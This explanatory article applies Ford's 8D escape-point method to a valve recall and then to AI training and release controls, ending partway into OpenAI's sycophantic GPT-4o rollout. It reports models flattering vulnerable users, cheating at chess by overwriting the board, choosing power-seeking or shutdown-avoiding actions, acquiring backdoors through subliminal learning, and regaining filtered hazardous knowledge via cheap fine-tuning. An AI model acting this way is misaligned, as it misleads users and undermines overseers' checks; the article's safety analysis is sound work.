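# Escape Points: Using Ford's 8D Method to Find Which AI Safety Control Missed a Harmful Behaviour

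## What is an escape point, and how is it used on a car part?

8D, short for "eight disciplines", is a method teams use to find out why a product went wrong and keep it from happening again. Ford Motor Company documented it in a manual in 1987. It is now routine in the car industry and has spread to food production, health care and electronics. In the current form of the method, the team asks what caused each defect and which check, closest to the cause, should have caught it but did not. The escape point is the place where that check failed, or where there should have been a check.

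When an AI model behaves harmfully after release, its developers face the same two questions, because the model went through filters and tests before the public used it. "Escape" here means that a defect got past an inspection. It does not refer to a model getting out of its test environment.

The method began in Ford's powertrain organisation, which makes engines and transmissions. Its executives wanted designers, manufacturing engineers and production staff to work together on recurring faults. In 1986 they commissioned a manual and a course, and the manual appeared a year later as *Team Oriented Problem Solving*. Some accounts trace the idea further back, to a 1974 US military standard on nonconforming material, though that standard lacks 8D's step-by-step structure. In the late 1990s Ford revised the method under the name Global 8D, adding a preparatory step, D0, and the escape point.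 Some versions in use still leave escape points out, according to AllAboutLean's *The Eight Disciplines Problem Solving (8D)*, part of a blog series on manufacturing.

Ford had occasion to explain the method to an outsider in January 2024. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was investigating broken engine valves and asked how the company had found the cause. Ford (2024) replied with a summary of its internal manual, which comes down to this:

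- D0: decide whether the symptom calls for a full 8D, and take emergency action if customers need protection at once.
- D1: form a small team with the knowledge, time and authority to fix the problem.
- D2: describe the problem in numbers, including where and when it does not occur.
- D3: put containment in place, that is, temporary action that shields customers until the permanent fix is ready.
- D4: find and verify the root cause (the condition that produced the defect), and find the escape point.
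- D5: choose a permanent corrective action for the cause, verify that it will work without bad side effects, and look at the escape point again.
- D6: carry out the corrective action, improve the controls at the escape point, and monitor the results.
- D7: change policies and procedures so that this problem and others like it do not return.
- D8: record the lessons and thank the team.

### Finding the escape point

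In D4, the team looks for the escape point, the place in the process closest to the origin of the problem where the root cause's effect "should have been detected and contained but was not", in Ford's words. To find it, the team starts at the cause, follows the product downstream, and stops at the first place where somebody should have noticed the effect.

A common alternative wording defines the escape point as the earliest control point after the root cause that should have detected the problem. A control point is any step at which someone could detect a defect and stop it. On a straight production line, this wording and Ford's identify the same spot, since the first control after the cause is also the nearest one. In practice, though, people may read "earliest" as earliest in time, forget "after the root cause", and blame a design review that took place years before the defect existed.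 "Control point" can also suggest that a check was already there, whereas Ford's phrase, "place in the process", lets a team name a spot where the right check was missing. This difference matters for the valves below.

The hard part of applying either version is deciding what a control "should have" detected. A defective part passes many people on its way to the customer, most of whom have no reason to find the defect. A paint inspector who misses a flaw inside the steel, for example, has not let it escape. Calling a control an escape point therefore requires a judgement about what it was for and what it could reasonably have revealed.

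*8D report*, a guide from the industrial software maker Siemens, separates the two inquiries into an "occur" path, for finding out why the defect arose, and an "escape" path, for finding out why it reached the customer. The team follows each path with its own "five whys", asking why repeatedly until it finds something it can change. The separation is useful because answering one question doesn't answer the other. If a grinding wheel ran too hot, that explains why the metal was damaged, but not why the damaged parts were shipped. Better inspection would catch more of those parts, but the wheel would still run too hot and damage the metal.

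Repairing the detection is still useful after the corrective action has removed the cause. AllAboutLean notes that the problem may come back even when everyone is confident it won't, and that other products may have similar problems nobody knows about. A repaired control also lets the team check its diagnosis, because in Siemens's account of D6, any further escapes after the fix mean that the team got the root causes wrong. Without that control, the team would have to wait for customers to report the mistake.

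On this view, it also makes sense that the escape point comes up in three steps. It belongs in D4 because the team can't tell which point is "closest to the cause" until it has located the cause. If the team changes its mind about the cause, the escape point may move too. In D5 the team picks a fix, which may remove the step where the check stood or give the defect a new form that the old check would miss. This is probably why the team is told to re-evaluate the escape point at that stage in Ford's summary, although no reason is given there. In D6 the team has to make the improvement work in production.

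### Overheated valves

An intake valve is a steel part, shaped like a long-stemmed mushroom, that opens to let air into an engine cylinder. Small metal locks called keepers fit into narrow grooves near the tip of the stem and hold the valve to its spring. In 2021, valves in Ford's 2.7 and 3.0 litre EcoBoost V6 engines began to break at the third groove. A broken valve could drop into the cylinder and hit the piston, and the engine then typically had to be replaced.

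NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the Office of Defects Investigation's case, lists 1,066 vehicles with reports of failure among the 411,315 under investigation. It records no crashes or injuries. The failures were concentrated in vehicles built between May and October 2021. Ford (2024) gave a rate of 8 reports per 1,000 vehicles for that period, compared with 2 per 1,000 for the whole investigated population.

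Ford's engineers examined the broken surfaces under an electron microscope to find where each crack had begun, then cut the valves lengthwise at that point. They found the cause in the grooves, where the steel had taken a white, brittle form (Ford, 2024). Valve steel gets its strength from a heat treatment (Ford, 2024). The manufacturer heats the valve above its austenitizing temperature and cools it fast, which produces a hard but brittle structure called martensite. The manufacturer then warms the steel again, a step called tempering, to remove most of the brittleness. If a later grinding operation heats the surface above the austenitizing temperature again, the surface cools quickly and turns back into brittle martensite, but this time it isn't tempered. The new martensite also takes up more room than the steel it replaces, and because only the surface expands, stress is locked into it.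 Engineers call this damage grinding burn.

The temperature limit depends on the alloy. In May 2018 Ford changed the valve's alloy from Silchrome 1 to Silchrome Lite, which Ford's *Parts Change Log* (2024) attributes to cost reduction. Silchrome Lite crosses the threshold at 857 to 885 °C, compared with 1,000 to 1,050 °C for Silchrome 1, so the change reduced the grinding operation's margin for error by more than 100 °C.

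For three years this did not matter much. The spike in failures began with engines whose valves were made while the supplier, Eaton's plant in Kearney, Nebraska, was raising its output. Ford also noted that it still used Silchrome Lite from another supplier in certain other engines. So it took both a heat-sensitive alloy and a grinding process that ran too hot to break the valves.

Eaton's 8D reports on the valves are public because NHTSA posted them with Ford's answers. Eaton's *JT4E-6507-AB Keeper Groove Burn* (2021), opened on 18 October, is an eight-page form filled in by a quality supervisor and two metallurgical technicians. It has separate chains of "why" questions for technical, detection and management causes.

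On the technical side, the team wrote that grinding was aggressive enough to reharden the steel because the wheel speed or feed rate was too high. They suggested, with a question mark, that this was because the specifications dated from Silchrome 1. On the detection side, the only check for burn had been a visual inspection of the groove, which people had thought adequate and which had been standard practice for more than 50 years. On the management side, operators had the same job instructions for both alloys, and the instructions allowed wide ranges for all the grinding settings.

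Eaton's form has no box marked "escape point", but the escape point is easy to infer from these detection causes. Eaton's *Intake Valve Process Flow Diagram* lists 28 steps from raw bar to final packing, with the grooves ground at step 14. The nearest place to catch the burn was that same step, where Eaton relied on visual inspection to detect a change in the steel's microstructure.

The fix was a metallographic check at the grinding step, which Eaton dated to 30 July 2021. A technician cuts up a sample valve, mounts the piece, etches it to reveal its structure, and compares it under a microscope with reference images. Eaton did this at machine set-up and once per shift. Ford (2024) told the regulator that the check did not become part of the two companies' written control agreement until 7 September 2021.

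The same complaint from Ford led to another 8D with another escape point. Eaton's *JT4E-6507-AB High Tip End Hardness* (2021) deals with failed valves that measured 58 to 60 on the Rockwell C hardness scale near the grooves, where the form gives a maximum of 57. Eaton's technicians checked hardness only at the tip of the valve, because they believed the tip represented the whole hardened zone. Their instructions were also to make tips as hard as possible, because the earlier concern had been wear. The escape point was at the hardening operation, step 12, where the technicians used a suitable instrument in the wrong place. The investigators could easily have missed this if they had insisted on a single explanation for the broken valves.

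The grinding report does not follow the 8D method neatly. The team listed the missing metallographic check as root cause number 1 and the aggressive grinding as number 2, which mixes the escape with the occurrence. The only permanent corrective action on the form is the new inspection. The box for "issue closed" was ticked even though tests of the coolant supply, the grinding settings and the dressing of the wheel were still scheduled for the week of 1 November 2021. Eaton had also begun the repair about eleven weeks before it opened the 8D, though starting the work before the paperwork is probably common.

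Ford dealt with the cause mainly by going back to the old alloy. Engines with Silchrome 1 valves entered vehicle production on 15 October 2021. Ford logged the reason as better robustness to variation in groove grinding, meaning that the valve was more tolerant of a hot grinding wheel. NHTSA also mentions several process improvements at around the same time.

The control agreement for the new valve illustrates D5 well, though it may not have been written with that step in mind. Ford's *Special Characteristics Communication and Agreement* (2021) combines the new alloy with a microscope check for burn, an upper limit on hardness, hourly hardness tests and an instruction to hold each batch, even though the alloy's greater tolerance might have been an excuse to drop the extra inspections.

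### Why later checks missed the damage

After step 14, halfway through the process, every valve went through four inspections: an automated check of its critical features (step 22), an electromagnetic check for cracks (step 25), another to confirm the alloy (step 26) and a visual check by an operator (step 27). A burnt valve would pass step 26 because it was made of the correct alloy. It would normally pass step 25 too because, according to Ford, the crack begins only once the valve is under load in a running engine. These controls worked as intended on other defects, but adding more of the same kind would not have helped catch burnt valves.

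A burnt valve could also run in an engine for some time without harm. According to Ford, a valve cracks only if it is burnt, it takes a sideways load, and that load lines up with the burn. The sideways load comes from the layout of a V6. On the left bank of cylinders, the lever that opens the valve can twist slightly and knock against the valve tip, while on the right bank the lever aligns itself. Of the returned engines with a confirmed fracture, 363 had it on the left bank and 8 on the right.

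The burn is also uneven around the groove. A burnt patch that faces away from the load is stressed only if the valve turns and brings it into line, and no part of the engine is designed to turn the valve. Vibration turns it at random, typically from about 3,000 revolutions per minute and reliably above 5,000, but most customers drive below 3,000. A defective valve could therefore survive an ordinary drive or a short engine test at low speed. Even so, most defective valves failed early, and 87 percent of the reports to Ford came at 10,000 miles or less.

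Before the change to Silchrome Lite, Ford ran three engine fatigue tests, each designed to reach at least 35 million full-load cycles at speeds from idle to the engine's maximum. Ford (2024) reported that the valves passed. Running at those speeds would have rotated the valves. But the tests were done years before the plant raised its output, presumably on valves from a grinding process that was under control, so they could show only that the alloy was strong enough when properly ground.

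Whether the 2018 validation is an escape point depends on which root cause the team names. If the cause is overheated grinding in 2021, the validation is not an escape point, because it came before the cause. If the cause is the choice of an alloy with less tolerance for heat, the validation is the nearest control, and the team should ask why nobody tested badly ground valves. Both descriptions fit the facts, and this freedom in naming the cause is one thing that critics of root-cause methods dislike. The grinding step is the more useful answer for a factory trying to stop bad valves this month, but the validation test may well be more useful to an engineer planning the next change of alloy.

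### A new control for cars already on the road

The new alloy and the microscope protected only future buyers. NHTSA observed that when Ford changed production, it took no field action for the cars people already owned from the bad months. In 8D terms, Ford's containment did not extend to cars that had left the factory. According to Ford's *Recall No. 24S55 Chronology* (2024), the company opened an investigation in January 2022, after 22 engines failed within three months of sale, and approved a recall in August 2024. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which announced the recall, Ford listed 90,736 vehicles and estimated that 1 percent of them had the defect.

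Ford still had to find the bad valves. Nobody can cut up and etch a valve inside a customer's engine, and replacing all 90,736 engines to get rid of about 900 bad ones would be very expensive. Instead, a dealer connects a diagnostic computer that works out how many cycles the engine has completed. If the count is above a certain threshold, the car needs no further test, evidently because a bad valve would probably have broken by then. If it is below, the engine has to run at high speed to make up the missing cycles.

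This running test takes 55 minutes. Ford's *Certain 2021-2022 Model Year Various Vehicles* (2025) instructs technicians to change the oil, make sure the tank holds at least two gallons of fuel, park the car outside, and leave the engine running untouched. If the engine runs for the full 55 minutes, the car passes. If it shuts down early, the technician tries to restart it. The technician replaces the engine if it will not start or makes suspicious noises, and repeats the procedure if it restarts and sounds normal. For the Explorer and the Aviator, the version of the instructions in Ford's *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2026) also has the technician remove an underbody shield before the test.

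Ford's account of the fracture explains why high speed should expose a bad valve, although its instructions do not. High speed rotates the valves, which is likely to bring a burnt patch into the path of the load, and it also adds load cycles quickly. The procedure tests for a burnt valve by creating the conditions in which one breaks, without measuring the burn itself. It takes place in a dealer's car park, where an engine failure endangers nobody.

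Ford also does not treat a pass as a guarantee. Its *Customer Satisfaction Program 24N12* (2026) offers a free engine if a valve breaks after the car has completed the recall, for up to 10 years or 150,000 miles. This is a sensible way to handle a control with imperfect sensitivity, which is the probability that the control flags a defect when one is present. Coverage is a separate weakness, since 52,222 of the 90,736 vehicles, or about 58 percent, had received the remedy by the first quarter of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V635* (2026).

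### What the method takes for granted

The search for an escape point worked on the valves because valve-making has certain features, four of which matter most.

One is an ordered process. A valve goes through 28 numbered steps in one direction, so "the nearest control after the cause" refers to a definite place. The order also lets investigators trace a broken engine to a production date, and the date to what was happening in the plant. Ford's knowledge of the process was incomplete. Ford (2024) warned the regulator that its assembly plants do not use parts strictly in the order they arrive, and acknowledged that, as the customer, it did not have details of every machine at Eaton. Eaton could still reconstruct the order.

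The method also needs a cause that someone can switch on and off. Siemens's test for a root cause is that the problem is present when the cause is present and absent when the cause is absent. Failures of the valves rose in May 2021 and fell sharply for vehicles built after October, which seems to fit this test, but the alloy, the process and the inspections all changed within about three months. The field data support the changes as a package but don't show how much each contributed. It is still safe to assume that the cause can be switched on and off here, because an engineer can grind one batch of valves hot and another cool, keep everything else the same, and compare them under the microscope.

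Saying that a control "should have caught" a defect presupposes a written specification, and the record of what was specified for these valves is not entirely clear. Ford's chronology describes the valves as harder than the design specification allowed, and Eaton's form gives a maximum hardness of 57. Yet the control agreement in force until 7 September 2021 set only a minimum, 50, and did not mention grinding burn. An inspector following that agreement could have correctly passed a valve with a hardness of 59. The claim that the plant should have caught these valves therefore depends partly on engineering judgement until that date, after which anyone can check it against a number.

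Finally, the measurement has to be repeatable. Two technicians who test the same piece of steel should get nearly the same hardness, and two who look at the same etched section should agree on whether it is burnt. Both new checks destroy the valve, so Eaton can examine only a few per shift. That is reasonable if burn comes from a badly set machine and affects long runs of valves, but much less so if it affects only an occasional valve. The measurement also has to track the harm. *Grinder Burn*, a conference presentation on a separate investigation, describes trying acid etching, ammonium persulfate etching and magnetic particle inspection to find a fast and accurate way to detect burnt parts. It also reports that lightly burnt parts did not fail. In a case like that, somebody has to decide how much burn is too much. Ford's valves don't require that decision, because their standard allows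 no heat-damaged metal at the root of the groove.

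## What are the control points in the making of an AI model?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, is made in a sequence of steps, as a valve is. Its developers collect text, mostly from the web, and filter out what they don't want. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and picks up facts and skills as it does. Many developers end pretraining with a shorter phase on better data, called midtraining or annealing. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

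The developers then test the candidate, decide whether to release it, and watch how it behaves in use. The table lists the control points in this process. The order of the checks after training roughly follows OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Other developers may order or combine the checks differently.

| Control point | What it examines | What it produces | Who or what decides | What counts as a miss |
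|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Documents or single tokens, before training | A score for each | A classifier, with a threshold set by staff | Harmful material stays in the training data |
| Pretraining checks | Saved copies of the half-trained model | Prediction error, benchmark scores | Research staff | A dangerous ability grows unnoticed |
| Review of fine-tuning data | Example questions and answers | Flagged examples | Staff or classifiers | Examples that teach bad behaviour get through |
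| Reward checks in reinforcement learning | The model's answers and their scores | Score trends, samples of top answers | The training team | The reward favours a bad behaviour and nobody notices |
| Offline evaluation | Responses to a fixed set of prompts or tasks | A pass rate or average score | A fixed rule or a model grader | The behaviour is present but the score looks normal |
| Red teaming and hands-on testing | Conversations in which people attack or explore the model | Reports and impressions | Expert testers | Nobody tries the situation that brings the behaviour out |
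| Small user trial | Reactions of a small share of users | Ratings, preferences, usage figures | Product staff | Users like the harmful behaviour or don't notice it |
| Release gate | The results of all the earlier checks | Release, delay or rejection | Managers or a fixed rule | The model goes out despite good reason to hold it |
| Staged rollout | The first real traffic | A decision to widen, pause or reverse | Operations staff | Everyone has the model before the problem shows |
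| Monitoring in use | Conversations, complaints, logs | Alerts and incident reports | Classifiers, then staff | Harm goes on without an alert |

The early controls check what goes into a model, while the later ones check how the model behaves. A data filter is applied before there is any behaviour to observe, so its designers have to guess what the model will learn from each document. An offline evaluation measures the behaviour directly but provides little information about where it came from.

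Reinforcement learning is unusual because the reward signal is used both to check the model's answers and to train the model. If the signal scores a bad kind of answer too highly, the model learns to give more answers of that kind. An investigator would then treat the signal as part of the cause and look for the escape point in whatever checks the training team ran on the scores.

Offline evaluation often gives only a pass or a fail, decided by a fixed rule or by a model grader (a language model that judges another model's output). In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They point out that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.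 Their examples also include agents that refunded or charged airline customers more than double the correct amount. The evidence of harm was in the logs, so an evaluator who kept only the scores would have missed it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, describes two other weaknesses of scores. Test questions often leak into training data, and most post-training evaluations of reasoning models vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up stays the same. This variation can hide a small rise in bad behaviour.

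People catch some of the problems that scores miss. Red teamers try to make the model misbehave, as an attacker would, while hands-on testers use it in ordinary ways and notice when something feels wrong. A small user trial, or A/B test, gives the new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. This trial can miss a harmful behaviour that users enjoy, because the behaviour can improve the results.

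The release gate adds no measurement of its own, but it determines whether the results from the other control points affect the release. After release, a company that hosts its model can put users back on an older version, which Ford could not do with engines. A developer who publishes the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) gives up that option, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep and modify it.

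### What data filters remove

If the root cause of a behaviour is a batch of documents, the data filter is the first control after that cause. Researchers can test the filter unusually well by pretraining one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing the two.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They compared several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that language models had written for the test. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given a prompt describing what to flag, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged), and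 a perfect score is 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus.

Filtering with the small classifier cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model's margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on tests of prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. But when the team added the large model as a second step, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly above the unfiltered level. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to rank the classifiers. Manufacturers face a similar problem when a gauge is accurate on reference samples but not on the production line.

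O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter to remove knowledge related to biological threats from training data. The first stage is a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers and other documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, more than 90 percent of the total, stay in the data. The rest go to a small classifier that sorts them by meaning. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

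The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything on the blocklist, about 8 percent of pretraining documents and 9 percent of those in the final phase. The filtered models did no better than chance when the test made them rate each answer separately, so that they couldn't compare the options. Filtering didn't affect their general abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. However, the filtered models answered well when the question included a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could still look up what the filter kept it from memorising.

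Filtering training data by whole documents may be too coarse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early model GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments quoted in English pages. They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. The model trained on document-filtered data matched an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less.

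That result depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and their best classifier's labels already differed from the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text partly compensates for these errors but weakens the model's other abilities. A more basic limit is that the classifier identifies tokens about medicine, while the aim is to remove tokens that make the model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some of these tokens may pass the filter because they don't look medical.

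### How long the filtering lasts

The evidence conflicts on how hard it is to restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Such models could help someone design a dangerous virus, and their developers usually publish the weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models and barely changed performance on other proteins. Most of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored what it had lost, at a computing cost of $47 to $79.

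*Deep Ignorance* also estimates that one of its fine-tuning attack runs would cost about 50 dollars, provided the attacker has the skill and a suitable dataset. The computing is therefore cheap, even for an attack that takes ten thousand steps.

*DETER* (2026) found that a model of about 1 billion parameters regained filtered medical knowledge after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, or 2.09 million when an added training step had actively suppressed the knowledge. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models were smaller and recovery meant predicting medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does, which may be easier than answering expert questions. By either measure, filtering delays someone who has the weights and wants to restore the knowledge. If that person later misuses the model, the filter may have worked as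 well as its designers could expect, so it would be unfair to call it the escape point.

Filters can also target a model's tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile machines, which removed 9.3 percent of pretraining documents. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of which was harmful but would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained on filtered data chose it 31 percent of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data, at about 1 percent of the total, lowered the rate to 9 percent. So even where filtering helps,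 repairing a filter may not be the best corrective action.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these filters rely on harmful training data looking harmful, or at least relevant. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that unwanted traits can emerge from such data.

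In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. Researchers give a "teacher" model a preference for, say, owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student comes to prefer owls too. This works when the teacher and student come from the same base model, but in the original experiments it failed when the base models differed. That suggests the trait is carried by slight patterns in the data that only a closely related model picks up.

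*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more worrying traits than harmless animal preferences. In one experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. This is a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat in a chess game that can be won only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the model before training. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3 percent of games.

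Skills can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. For some other traits, including the backdoor and the cheating, the strongest results came from giving the student the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than finished text.

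The effect may be narrower than these numbers suggest. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In the paper's experiments, the transfer weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test with wolves as the trait, a student mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers when it saw the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9 percent when those were missing. The students in *Beyond Owls* were all trained with LoRA, so their results extend the range of traits but don't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA. The risk looks most serious for companies that use LoRA to adapt models on data from a related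 model, which is a common practice.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the data did not stop traits from reaching the student in many configurations. A modified training procedure reduced the transfer while keeping most of what the student was meant to learn. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight fine-tuning tasks it tested, and presents a method that detects and prevents the transfer without harming task performance.

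The trait may not even need text to spread. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a preference passing from a model grader to the model in training through the grader's scores alone. The transfer was unreliable, and the experimenters did not detect it when they built the grader on a different model. Still, the result means that a team could inspect every answer and every score and find nothing odd.

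A content filter that passes a list of numbers from a cheating teacher model is not the escape point, just as the paint inspector was not, because reading the numbers more carefully would not have helped. The right check was missing. The best place for it was where the data arrived, when someone could have asked which model wrote the data, what traits that model had, and whether it shared a base model with the model in training.

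### Persona vectors

Another way to inspect data is to measure how the model responds to it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery or malice.

To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait in some responses and to suppress it in others. They average the activations in each group and subtract the second average from the first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several uses for the result, including steering a model toward or away from the trait. For a control point, the useful one is screening data before training. The screener compares an example's answer with the answer the model would have given by itself:

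score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Here v is the persona vector and a( ) is the average activations on an answer. A high score means the example pulls the model toward the trait. Because the score compares the example with the model's own answer, a rude example gets a low score if the model would have been just as rude.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores pick out the right examples. They used datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The team removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and measured how malicious it was. Removing them made the model substantially less malicious in every setting.

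They also compared persona vectors with influence functions, an established method that estimates how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 142 with the formula above. A simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer took 57 seconds. In many settings the quick methods did about as well as influence functions, though a slower method that combines the two approaches did best.

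The datasets in that test were plainly bad. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on material that a human reviewer would probably pass, namely wrong answers to ordinary questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. After training on mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent with mildly wrong ones to over 60 percent with the most wrong. Misalignment increased with how strongly the model had disbelieved the training answers.

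They then changed single facts from recent news and made two datasets for each false fact. One came from instructions to assert the fact and never admit it was false. The other described a world in which the fact was true. The first kind did more damage for 11 of the 12 facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset, and a model grader looking for harm flagged at most 1.2 percent. Both caught 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice, so they were working as designed.

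Persona vectors gave both false versions higher scores for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulation than a matched true version, so they flagged a problem that the text classifiers missed. But the two false versions scored about the same, although one misaligned the model more. A developer could therefore use the scores to select datasets for review, but not to predict how much harm a dataset would do. False alarms are also likely, because developers often teach models about things that have changed in the world, and a correct update looks the same as a falsehood to a model that learned the old facts.

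### Three kinds of miss

Once investigators know which control was nearest the cause, they need to find out how it failed, because the repair depends on it.

In some cases no control looked for the behaviour. The repair is to build one, which requires defining the behaviour, writing a test for it, and deciding where in the process the test belongs. A record of which model generated the training data would be one such control. Tightening the existing content filter would not help, because it checks what the data contains rather than which model produced it.

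In other cases the team ran a control that was too weak or too narrow. Eaton's technicians measured hardness with a suitable instrument but at the wrong end of the hardened zone. Anthropic's large classifier did well on synthetic documents but badly on real ones. In such cases the team should keep the control and change its threshold, sample, grader or the material they validated it on. They can then check the repair by replay, running the improved control on saved data or an old version of the model to see whether it catches the failure.

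A control can also raise a warning that somebody overrules. In that case the test worked, and a better one won't necessarily help because the same people could overrule it too. The release gate needs repair, including who has the authority to stop a launch and how much evidence they need. Not every warning should block a release, since testers sometimes raise false alarms. But the team should be able to say why it set a warning aside, and revisit that reason if the warning proves right.

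One launch can include all of these. OpenAI reported that it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 without a launch test for flattery, with behaviour tests that were too narrow, and despite testers' doubts.

It isn't always clear whether a control was missing or just weak. For example, a suite of safety tests aimed at malicious users may not test whether the model flatters ordinary users. A workable rule is to ask what it would have taken to catch the failure. If more prompts or a lower threshold would have been enough, the control was weak. If someone would have had to think of testing for something new, there was no control for that behaviour, even if there was a safety test suite.

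### Escape analysis in software

The closest precedent for this kind of inquiry is escape analysis in software testing. Programmers usually test at several levels: unit tests check one small piece of code, integration tests check how pieces work together, and system tests check the whole program. A bug that still reaches a customer is called an escaped defect. For each one, the team asks which level should have caught it first and why it didn't.

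Suppose a billing program charges customers twice on 29 February. A unit test of the date calculation could have revealed the bug, so a team that adds only a system test for double charges has fixed the wrong level of testing. A better fix is to add a unit test that uses that date. The team runs the new test on the old code to confirm that it fails and on the corrected code to confirm that it passes, then keeps the test to catch the bug if it returns. Many teams also track the share of known defects that they found before release to see whether their testing is improving.

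Much of this carries over to AI models, including the ordered levels of testing, the search for the earliest one that should have caught the problem, and trying a new test on the old version. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update covers why its review missed the problem and which checks to change, but it doesn't use 8D terms, so reading it that way is a reconstruction. The analogy is weaker for the defect itself. A programmer can usually point to the faulty lines, and the date bug appears every time the test runs. A language model can give a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time, and nobody can point to a line that produced the difference.

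## Which control missed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, the default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when flattery or agreement was bad for them. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later. On 2 May, the company published a post-mortem covering the suspected cause, the checks before launch and the decision to go ahead. The post-mortem contains enough detail to reconstruct most of the eight disciplines, though OpenAI didn't organise it that way.

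### Rollout and rollback

The rollout reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

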